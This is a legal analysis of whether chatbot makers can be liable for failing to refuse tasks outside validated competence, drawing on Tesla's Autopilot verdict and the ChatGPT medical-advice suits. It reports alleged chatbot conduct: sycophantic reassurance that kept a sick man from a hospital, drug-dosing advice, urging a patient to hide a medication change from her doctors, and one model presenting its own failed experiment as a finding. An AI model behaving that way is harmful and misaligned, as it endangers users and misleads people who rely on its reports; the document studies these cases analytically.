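The Chamber adds that ordinary consumers in 2019 would not have expected a car to restrict where they could use Autopilot. That may be true, but Florida's test doesn't require consumers to anticipate a particular safeguard. The plaintiffs argued that a reasonable consumer would expect a manufacturer to limit the technology to places where it was safe.

The evidence on what drivers expected of the car was mixed. McGee testified that he thought it would stop for a parked vehicle, but he also said he knew that it would not stop for signs and that he was responsible for driving safely. Tesla had aired a commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, although nobody showed that McGee had seen it. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. A company should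 worry about a misunderstanding that common, but the figure suggests that most drivers did not share it.

#### Trade-offs and innovation

The Chamber gives automatic braking as an example of a safety feature with its own dangers. A car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for hazards that aren't there, and the car behind may hit it. This risk has little to do with geofencing, which would have left McGee driving an ordinary car. A geofence would have had other drawbacks, since drivers would have lost steering assistance on many roads, and a map error could have shut Autosteer off on a suitable highway.

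Those drawbacks would be serious if Autopilot made drivers safer even on roads like Card Sound Road. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers, and Tesla published a safety report to support similar claims. The plaintiffs said the report did not represent the true accident rates. Even an accurate overall average would not show whether Autopilot made drivers safer on these roads, because it could combine easy highway miles with much harder driving. That would require comparing drivers with and without Autopilot on the roads where Tesla advised against using it.

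The Chamber also argues that the verdict punishes innovation because Tesla might have limited its liability by leaving out driver assistance. But the plaintiffs contended only that a car with Autopilot needs geofencing, and a car without automated steering has nothing to geofence. The worry about innovation is more convincing as an objection to the size of the award.

### Would a geofence have prevented the crash?

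The plaintiffs had more trouble with causation than with feasibility. Moore accepted that phones distract drivers in all cars and that other people had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. A geofence would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and he could have crashed the same way while driving manually. Cummings conceded that whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot was speculative. According to Tesla, she also had no study showing that its drivers reach for dropped items more often when Autopilot is on.

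Moore inferred that McGee would probably have been more engaged and better able to react without Autosteer, because he would have had to steer for himself, and a driver who looks away for long while steering is likely to drift out of the lane. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida accepted this as sufficient for trial, because the plaintiffs did not have to rule out every other explanation. They needed only a reasonable basis for concluding that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injuries.

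The inference is reasonable, but McGee's 23 strikeouts support it less than they might seem to. Strikeouts could occur only while Autopilot was on, so they don't show how attentive he was without it.

The geofencing theory avoided one of the main disputes, which was whether McGee had disabled automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. Both sides agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree, and the claim that Autosteer should never have been available on that road does not depend on what the brakes could have done.

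### The verdict and the appeal

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports compensatory damages of about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs, according to Fortune (2025), and Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

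To win punitive damages in Florida, plaintiffs must prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence, not just a defect. Before the trial, Judge Bloom allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages because Tesla "refused to geo-fence" Autopilot despite the safety board's warning and evidence that it could have done so. A company that knows its system lacks such a limit and could add one therefore risks punitive damages as well as compensatory ones.

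Tesla asked for a new trial or a judgment in its favor, arguing that the verdict "flies in the face of basic Florida tort law" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). Bloom rejected the request on February 20, 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

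Tesla then appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, in case No. 26-10858. On July 9, 2026, the Chamber's coalition and several others filed briefs supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If it does neither, they want it to reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending that month.

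The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy center that promotes free enterprise, argued against any punitive damages. It relied on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected them in another Autopilot case and described the system as state of the art. Bloom had declined to follow *Banner*, which was at an earlier stage and apparently had no evidence in its record that other manufacturers had avoided the danger or that Tesla could have. The Eleventh Circuit could side with Tesla on punitive damages and still uphold the finding of liability.

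Even if the whole verdict survives, it will not establish that the missing geofence alone was a defect. The plaintiffs argued several defects together, and jurors could have relied on the weak monitoring, the lack of braking or the warnings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the verdict, writes that the jury agreed with the plaintiffs about geofencing, driver monitoring and braking, but the reported fault shares and damages do not separate the three.

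Florida law also made the case easier to bring. Bloom followed *Aubin* in her discussion of the failure to brake and did not require the plaintiffs to offer a reasonable alternative design. They offered one anyway, and their evidence about Tesla's existing controls would probably also have helped them in states that require one.

### What carries over to a chatbot

Suppose the company behind the epilepsy patient's chatbot tells users not to rely on it for medication decisions. If the chatbot then writes her a withdrawal schedule, her lawyers can make the same argument as the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, that the company knew the use was unsuitable and allowed it anyway. The argument is stronger when the stated limit is specific. Tesla named the roads on which drivers should use Autosteer, whereas a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not identify any task as unsuitable.

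A company could respond by stating no limits, but that would make a failure-to-warn claim easier and might lead consumers to expect more of the chatbot.

The argument from existing controls partly applies to chatbots. A developer whose chatbot already refuses requests about weapons cannot easily claim that refusals are technically impossible, just as Tesla could not claim that it had no way to make Autosteer unavailable. But a chatbot must also recognize when to refuse. A car can detect an open door with a simple sensor, while a chatbot has to work out from a person's words what she is asking for and how risky it is.

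Competing chatbots could matter in the same way as Super Cruise. If one of them declined to write withdrawal schedules and remained popular, the woman's lawyers could cite it to show that refusal was feasible. The defendant would look for a distinction like Tesla's between hands-on and hands-off systems. It might argue that the rival sells a medical product and needs stricter safeguards.

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* also relied heavily on the car's logs, which Moore used to count McGee's strikeouts. A chatbot company's records could similarly show how often people ask for dosing schedules, if the plaintiff can get them. Electrek reported that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

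The two cases would differ more on causation. If a geofence had blocked Autosteer, McGee would have had to steer the car himself, so Moore had a fairly clear idea of what would have happened instead. What the epilepsy patient would have done after a refusal is much less certain.

The largest difference is that requests to a chatbot, unlike roads, have no fixed classification. A carmaker could classify Card Sound Road as a two-lane road long before anyone drove on it. The woman could ask for a withdrawal schedule outright, or she could ask the chatbot to halve a number every week, which looks like arithmetic. The developer would have to define the tasks for which it had validated the system, then build software to sort requests accordingly. That software would refuse some harmless requests and allow some dangerous ones. A plaintiff who proposed it as an alternative design would need to show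 how often it made each kind of error, whereas the plaintiffs in *Benavides* could point to road data already in the car.

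## Lawsuits over chatbots that answered medical and legal questions

People who blame ChatGPT's medical advice for an injury or a death have begun to sue its developer, OpenAI, and some of them argue that the chatbot should have refused to answer. So far the evidence comes mostly from complaints, the documents in which plaintiffs set out what they intend to prove. A complaint cannot establish what happened, because it gives one side's account and its lawyers choose which messages to quote. It is more useful as evidence of which legal theories lawyers think a court might accept and which safeguards they are willing to argue were missing.

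### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor living in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, describes about a year of conversations with GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

At first, ChatGPT's answers reminded Winters to see a doctor. When he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, it listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that these reminders faded as he used the chatbot more. In March 2025 it wrote him a dosing schedule for two supplements. In June he began having dizzy spells, and it told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure.

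During one episode, Winters lay on the floor and sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he was from his recliner. It explained how to get back to the chair and did not tell him to call for help. He then spent weeks mostly in the recliner, which he says ChatGPT advised. It allegedly suggested that his condition would not count as serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave".

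On July 13, 2025, Winters nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, with blood clots in both lungs. Hours earlier, ChatGPT had told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous".

According to the complaint, his doctors thought that the embolism had developed because he moved so little and that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizzy spells. If so, some clots may have formed before ChatGPT told him to keep still. That possibility weakens the claim that its advice caused them, but strengthens the claim that a hospital could have found them in time. OpenAI can answer that emergency staff examined him after a dizzy spell on June 8 and considered him stable. It can also ask why a man who resisted his family and his church would have listened to a chatbot's refusal. Winters answers that he resisted them because ChatGPT kept reassuring him.

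### Which refusal Winters says was missing

Winters's lawyers argue that GPT-4o was defective under both California tests from *Barker*. Under the consumer expectations test, they write that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions during a mental health crisis". That description fits other lawsuits against OpenAI better than the case of a man with undiagnosed blood clots. A stronger argument would be that consumers do not expect a chatbot to steer them away from a hospital.

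On risk and benefit, the plaintiffs list as defects GPT-4o's humanlike manner, its sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with users), its memory of past conversations, and prompts that keep users talking. They also say OpenAI failed to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically during medical crises.

The lawyers devote very little of the complaint to the alternative design. They say that safer designs were feasible because OpenAI had already built them for other purposes, "such as copyright infringement". ChatGPT refuses to reproduce song lyrics and movie scripts. According to the lawyers, OpenAI's moderation software also scores every message for several kinds of risk and acts when a score passes a threshold. They argue that the company could have used the same technology to stop Winters's conversations. They also claim that the lack of these safety devices "frustrated" his ability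 to manage his health. That wording follows the rule in *Perez v. Spa*, under which such evidence requires the manufacturer to justify its design.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had made the copyright comparison in their suit a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Like the evidence of Tesla's existing controls in *Benavides*, the comparison helps show that a refusal was feasible, but it does not show that OpenAI could tell which medical conversations to stop.

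The lawyers also ask for different safeguards in different parts of the complaint. They can be compared by applying each to the woman who asked for a lamotrigine schedule:

| Part of the complaint | Safeguard | Would it have blocked her schedule? |
|---|---|---|
| Design-defect claim | Ending conversations automatically during medical crises | Probably not, because she was well when she asked |
| Negligence claim | "Hard stops" for conversations involving medical care and for dangerous or incorrect advice | Yes, if they cover routine care |
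| Requested court order | Refusals of diagnosis and treatment questions that users cannot get around | Yes |
| Requested court order | A pause on OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe | Only if she was using one of those products |

The stop for medical crises is the easiest to defend as an alternative design because it would not affect most of ChatGPT's medical uses. Refusing every question about diagnosis and treatment is closer to a challenge to a whole product category, which courts usually reject.

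Only the pause depends on testing, so only it resembles a requirement to refuse tasks outside validated competence. The rule against diagnosis and treatment would apply however accurate the chatbot became. The lawyers cite a study as evidence of unreliability. In it, ChatGPT Health, a separate product, missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies. OpenAI launched that product in January 2026, about six months after the embolism, so the study is only indirect evidence about the model Winters used.

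### Other suits over medical advice

The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student, can argue more directly that ChatGPT should have refused, because they allege that it once did. ChatGPT at first would not advise Nelson about drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), but in 2024 an updated model allegedly began to suggest drugs and doses. On the day of his fatal overdose in May 2025, the chatbot allegedly recommended combining Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. His parents accuse OpenAI of deliberately removing safety measures to keep users engaged, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026).

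If the parents can prove this, they can offer OpenAI's earlier model as the alternative design, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that this design was infeasible. However, the earlier model allegedly refused because the drug use was illegal or dangerous. A verdict for the parents would therefore support refusals of harmful requests but have less bearing on harmless requests that the system may answer badly.

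A suit from October 2026 is much closer to the lamotrigine example. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license by designing a schedule for tapering her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They also allege that it encouraged her to cut her dose without supervision and to hide the change from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*).

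The Wans therefore allege both bad advice and something like manipulation, and their licensing claim implies that ChatGPT should not have written the schedule at all. The advice to hide the change could help them prove causation because it explains why no doctor stepped in. It also makes the case less useful as a precedent, since jurors could fault that advice without deciding whether ChatGPT may write a careful schedule and refer the patient to her doctor.

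CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that another man sued in autumn 2026 over advice on treating his mental health problems. He reportedly claims that the advice itself broke California law and led to a crisis.

State governments have also sued, but with a different kind of claim. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, which Florida had already sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states' examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide and violence, and they also mention poor tax advice. They also object to the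 claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable." OpenAI could meet much of this objection by describing ChatGPT more modestly, without making it refuse anything. The states' evidence could still help injured users in places where consumer expectations matter.

### Claims of practicing without a license

Several of these plaintiffs rely on licensing laws as well as product liability. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent to a person it was meant to protect. The defendant must then show that it took due care. Winters invokes this presumption under both a general ban on practicing medicine without a license and a newer law on AI systems that imply their advice comes from a licensed professional.

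This approach is attractive to plaintiffs who say a chatbot should have refused. If writing a personal treatment plan counts as practicing medicine, they would not have to prove how often the chatbot was wrong, and OpenAI could comply only by making ChatGPT decline or by involving a licensed professional.

Winters's version has two weaknesses. His own lawyers say the newer law took effect around January 1, 2026, more than five months after his embolism. The older ban applies to any "person" who practices medicine, and a court would have to decide whether a company does so when its software answers a question.

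Licensing is also a poor substitute for validated competence. A chatbot that had passed every relevant test would still have no license, so this theory could require it to refuse tasks it does well. Sometimes the only problem is that a chatbot falsely claims to be licensed. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed medical professionals and that one invented a license number. The company could fix that by preventing its characters from claiming credentials.

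The unlicensed-practice theory may matter more for legal advice, because bad legal advice usually causes financial loss rather than injury. Section 402A covers physical harm to people and property, so a person who loses a lawsuit after following a chatbot's advice would have trouble using strict product liability. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license through ChatGPT.

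### Is a chatbot a product?

The leading decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Conway of a federal trial court in Florida allowed Garcia's design-defect and failure-to-warn claims to proceed. The judge ruled that a product liability claim could be based on defects in the app's design, but not on the ideas and expression in its conversations.

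Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. An article in the National Law Review states that she found the chatbot was a product because Garcia focused on specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. They probably disagree because Conway was deciding only whether the claims could go forward, and the parties settled before anyone tested the claims against evidence.

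A missing refusal is hard to place on either side of Conway's line. Winters's lawyers treat it as a missing safety device, like the mat in *Alicea*. OpenAI can reply that Winters relied on what ChatGPT wrote, and that a rule against answering certain questions is a rule about content. That reply has some force against a ban on discussing diagnoses, but less against a requirement to refuse tasks the developer hasn't tested the system for, because that requirement doesn't depend on whether anyone objects to the ideas in the answer.

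In the California cases, OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". Accepting that description would not necessarily end Winters's case, because he pleads negligent design as well as strict liability. The National Law Review article therefore goes too far in predicting that the description will be "dispositive" if a court accepts it. In California's coordinated cases against social media companies, the trial judge dismissed the product liability claims in October 2023 but let the negligence claim continue, as she recounted in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). If a court held that ChatGPT is not a product, Winters would lose the favorable burden of proof from *Barker*, but he could still argue that a careful company would have built in a refusal.

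### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model composes the answer. Winters received a recovery plan built around his own symptoms and faith, which no other website user had posted. This weakens the argument a developer could make that the model only rearranges what other people wrote.

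The social media litigation suggests that the Section 230 defense may fail in California. In November 2025 a state judge again rejected it and sent three cases toward trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). The social media companies mostly displayed material that users had made, so they had a better claim to the protection than a chatbot developer has. But a trial judge's ruling does not bind the judge in the ChatGPT cases, and an appeals court could disagree.

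The First Amendment may give OpenAI a better defense. Conway declined to dismiss Garcia's claims on free speech grounds because she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage, but she left room for Character.AI to raise the point again. The headline of an advocacy group's announcement, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), overstates the ruling.

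A lawsuit's success may depend heavily on what the plaintiff asks for. Awarding Winters damages would punish OpenAI for conversations that allegedly kept a sick man away from a hospital. The order he wants would stop ChatGPT from answering anyone's questions about diagnosis or treatment, including those it can answer correctly. OpenAI could object that such an order restricts accurate information that millions of people want. A demand that ChatGPT refuse only where tests have not shown it to be reliable would restrict less and would probably be easier to defend.

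### How OpenAI has responded

OpenAI responded to the overdose suit by saying that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", Bloomberg Law reported. Its spokesperson added that Nelson had used a version that was no longer available, and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that OpenAI responded similarly to Winters, saying that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

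OpenAI has relied on its terms of use in court before. When Walters sued it for defamation over false statements by ChatGPT, OpenAI pointed to terms stating that the chatbot "is not fully reliable" and that users should take care in high-stakes contexts, according to Ballard Spahr (2024). The argument fits a defamation case better than an injury case, because in defamation it matters whether a reader would believe the statement. In an injury case, the terms may show that a user was partly at fault, but courts that follow the Third Restatement's comment l will still ask whether OpenAI could have removed the danger through design.

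Such statements can also help the plaintiff. According to Tech Justice Law, OpenAI changed its usage policies on October 29, 2025, to prohibit people from seeking personalized medical advice from ChatGPT without a licensed professional's involvement. That limit is about as specific as Tesla's limit on Autosteer. The change came too late to help Winters, who was injured in July 2025. But if ChatGPT wrote Bowen Wan's schedule after the change, her parents can argue that OpenAI had declared this use unsuitable and still allowed it.

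OpenAI would also struggle to call medical questions an unforeseeable misuse. Winters's lawyers allege that the company has acknowledged that more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for medical advice each week. OpenAI also sells a health product, which it describes as meant "to support, not replace, medical care".

OpenAI seems to be focusing more on improving its medical answers than on giving fewer of them. According to ArentFox Schiff, the company announced in May 2026 that a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had reduced factual problems in health answers by 71%, after more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 responses. OpenAI can use this to argue that better answers protect patients more than refusals do. A plaintiff can reply that the improvement came after the injury, and that a percentage reduction doesn't show how many serious errors remain.

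### Where the cases stand

Most of the California suits are now grouped in one proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle similar cases from different counties, so a single ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all of them.

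The plaintiffs in the first 12 cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Wrong answers to medical questions were not the main complaint. In one case, the plaintiffs blame GPT-4o for the mental illness and suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Winters's case has since joined the group, and Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law expects the four suits it filed on October 14 to follow. The early rulings may therefore come in suicide cases, where the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT should recognize a person in danger. A judge could agree without considering whether ChatGPT should decline ordinary medical tasks it has not been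 shown to do well.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided that a chatbot developer owed a user a refusal, or to have ruled on the merits of a design-defect claim against a language model. *Garcia* settled before any such ruling. A judge has let a suit over a murder-suicide continue against OpenAI, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but that decision is not a finding that ChatGPT was defective. Even if Winters won at trial, the question might remain unsettled, because jurors could blame the flattery or the fading reminders without agreeing that ChatGPT should have refused. To win on the argument that it should have refused tasks outside its validated competence, he would need evidence of which medical tasks OpenAI had tested GPT-4o on and how well it had done.

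## Whether validated competence can be defined for a general-purpose model

A court can hardly expect a chatbot to refuse tasks outside its validated competence if nobody can say where that competence ends. Carmakers have worked on this problem for longer than chatbot developers, and they address it by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. Tesla's advice about where to use Autosteer loosely described one.

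### How carmakers specify the boundary

The standard definition of a driving system's domain comes from SAE J3016, which also sets out the levels of driving automation. As quoted in *ODD-diLLMma* (Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum), the domain is the set of conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function", such as weather, location, time of day and type of road. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard, gives carmakers a format for writing down those conditions, grouped into scenery (roads and junctions), environment (weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own speed). A carmaker could specify divided highways, in daylight, without rain, below 80 mph. Engineers can test each condition, and the car can check many of them with a sensor or a map.

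The limits companies publish are much looser. Hildebrandt and colleagues examined the descriptions of ten commercial systems and found that General Motors ruled out rain for Super Cruise, while comma.ai ruled out only "heavy rain" for its steering system. Neither "rain" nor "heavy rain" has a fixed meaning.

The researchers then compared 1,500 road images with comma.ai's stated limits. Half came from scenes where three versions of the steering software agreed almost exactly. In the other half, the versions differed by more than 45 degrees, a sign that at least one had failed. In the newer of comma.ai's two datasets, 89% of the images with agreement were inside the limits, compared with 26% of the images with apparent failures. The limits were therefore informative even though they were loosely worded, but they didn't exclude all the apparent failures. They also included a picture of a hiking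 trail, because comma.ai had not thought to exclude trails.

Ryan and McDermid warn in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that relying on a human description of operating conditions gives false confidence. People describe driving conditions by what they find difficult, such as fog, but a trained model processes arrays of numbers and may fail under quite different conditions. One image-recognition model, for example, labeled street art on a building as a bus. Ryan and McDermid want engineers to investigate where a model actually works, although they are unsure how feasible that is. A written boundary therefore records what a company designed and tested for, but cannot guarantee that the model will perform well within it.

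### Carrying the idea over to AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed operational design domains for AI in general. She argued that nobody can evaluate a general model's safety without one, because the model has too many applications, each with its own risks.

Her version describes a use of AI under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or race, and assets such as data or money. Assessors work through the combinations and list the hazards. They rate each hazard by severity and frequency, add safeguards, and rate it again. If a model serves several fields, they repeat the assessment for each intended use.

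The epilepsy patient's chatbot is used for human health by members of the public with no doctor present. One hazard is a schedule that lowers the dose too fast. Its severity is easy to rate, but its frequency is hard to estimate, and Khlaaf leaves that as an open problem outside the scope of her paper. This is a serious gap for a court, because risk in the Hand formula is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

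Khlaaf offers a more immediately useful comparison with aircraft. Regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements, and there is no standard method for certifying a "generic" vehicle. She considers it unproductive to insist on first evaluating general models for every conceivable task. On this view, a general model's validated competence covers only the uses that someone has checked.

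### How uneven competence is

Success at one task often doesn't reliably predict success at similar ones, so a list of the tasks a model is validated for may have to be long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how coding agents speed up the company's own research and where their performance remains uneven. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for model inference and serving, which runs a finished model for its users. A category defined as "AI research" would include both tasks.

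The boundary of competence also moves over time. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the rise does not measure ability alone. Their choice of tasks could also partly explain the gap between monitoring and serving code.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. When Epoch asked the same model to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style, it produced a cluttered graph that communicated badly. Many people would have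 assumed that a model good at one of these tasks would be good at the other.

The following month, Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked Astra first overall on a test covering 11 fields, from biology to law, but considered it bad at software engineering.

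The boundary of a model's competence does not necessarily become easier to describe as the model improves. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Fable 5.2 often performs at an expert's level and that its remaining gaps are harder to explain because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. This also makes it harder for a developer to warn users about them.

### Three ways to draw the line

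A developer could define the boundary by subject, by type of input or action, or by the model's confidence on each request.

| Boundary | Who sets it | How to check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, such as no drug dosing | Developer, deployer or legislature | Send sample requests and count wrongful refusals and wrongful answers | One subject contains tasks the model does well and tasks it does badly |
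| Input or action, such as no unfamiliar type of image and no irreversible step by an agent | Developer for inputs, often the deployer for actions | Test the software that detects image types, and inspect an agent's permissions and logs | An input can look familiar and still defeat the model, and advice can cause harm without any action by the system |
| Confidence on each request | Developer or deployer, by choosing a threshold | Compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on realistic cases | The model can be confident and wrong |

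#### By subject

A subject boundary is the easiest to explain to users and jurors. A ban on drug dosing would have prevented the lamotrigine schedule, but it would also stop the chatbot from explaining what the label advises about valproate. The developer could narrow the ban to "personal schedules for stopping a prescription drug", but it would then have to define those terms, just as a carmaker has to define heavy rain.

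Someone also has to check whether each request falls within the validated limits. Hildebrandt and colleagues turned written driving limits into yes-or-no questions and had language models answer them about each road image. They report that this made checking up to 147% more efficient than a human baseline. A chatbot developer could similarly use a second model to check whether a user wants a personal dosing schedule. The results may not carry over, however, because interpreting half-explained medical questions is a different problem from classifying road images.

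#### By type of input or action

Limits on actions suit agents best. Ordinary software can hold every payment or file deletion until a person approves it, without assessing whether the agent understood its task. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend architectures of this kind, in which simpler components guard an AI system that engineers cannot fully understand. An action limit would not have protected the woman with epilepsy, because the chatbot only wrote text and she took the dangerous step herself.

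Limits on inputs are harder to get right. Khlaaf gives the example of a skin cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data did not properly represent those patients. A rule that accepted photographs of skin and rejected X-rays would let these cases through. The developer would already have to know about the weakness to write a rule that excluded them.

#### By confidence

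A confidence threshold can block tasks that nobody thought to list. The system answers only when its confidence score is high enough, and the threshold determines how many good answers it gives up to avoid bad ones.

The main weakness of a confidence check is that it can miss errors the model does not notice. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A confidence check would probably have missed this, since Astra showed no sign of noticing the flaw. This single case does not show how common such errors are. Confidence also differs from validation, because a model may be confident on a task that nobody has tested.

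The methods work better together. The developer of the woman's chatbot could bar it from giving personal withdrawal schedules for drugs that are dangerous to stop, and use a confidence threshold for other health questions.

### What a benchmark score validates

Developers often answer doubts about competence with benchmark scores. A prominent example in health is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians helped write the criteria for judging the replies. Another language model checks each reply against its criteria, which carry positive or negative points. The score is the share of possible points that the tested model earns.

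Suppose one of the conversations were the request for a lamotrigine schedule. A reply might earn 5 points for explaining why people taper, 7 for warning about seizures, 8 for telling the user to involve her doctor, and 5 for asking whether she takes valproate. A reply that did everything except ask about valproate would score 20 out of 25, or 80%, but if she did take it, the schedule could still be wrong for her. Such omissions are even harder to see in an average across thousands of conversations. The average also measures the quality of the text, not what patients do after reading it.

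The number of relevant cases matters too. If a system passes *n* independent and representative tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly *p* = 3/*n*

If 20 of the HealthBench conversations concerned drug withdrawal and a chatbot handled all of them safely, its true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 14%. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without an error. Bloomfield and Rushby use "assurance" to mean only a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound, such as one in a million uses. By the same calculation, that would take about three million tests without an error, and they conclude that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks. A jury would probably not require a chatbot to meet the one-in-a-million bound, but it would still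 need to know which error rate the developer had tested for.

Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's competence. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark designers favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks. They add that 65%, the highest average score in Epoch's October test, is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The passing score depends on how the model will be used, and a benchmark score does not specify that threshold.

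Poor results on a medical benchmark are stronger evidence of incompetence than good results are of competence. If a developer's own tests showed that its chatbot often failed to ask what other drugs users were taking, a plaintiff could use those results to prove that the company knew of the danger.

### Does a general model have an outside?

Developers can object that a general-purpose model, unlike a table saw, has no particular intended use, so no request can fall outside it. On this view, a jury that finds a boundary on the model's intended use has invented it after the injury. The same difficulty arises under laws that regulate products according to their intended purpose.

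The objection is strong against a rule that a chatbot must refuse every task nobody has validated. No one has tested chatbots on writing retirement toasts, for example, and a chatbot that refused all such requests would be close to useless. But a bad toast does not injure anyone, and Khlaaf's method rates hazards by severity. A developer could therefore require validation only for uses where an error can do serious harm.

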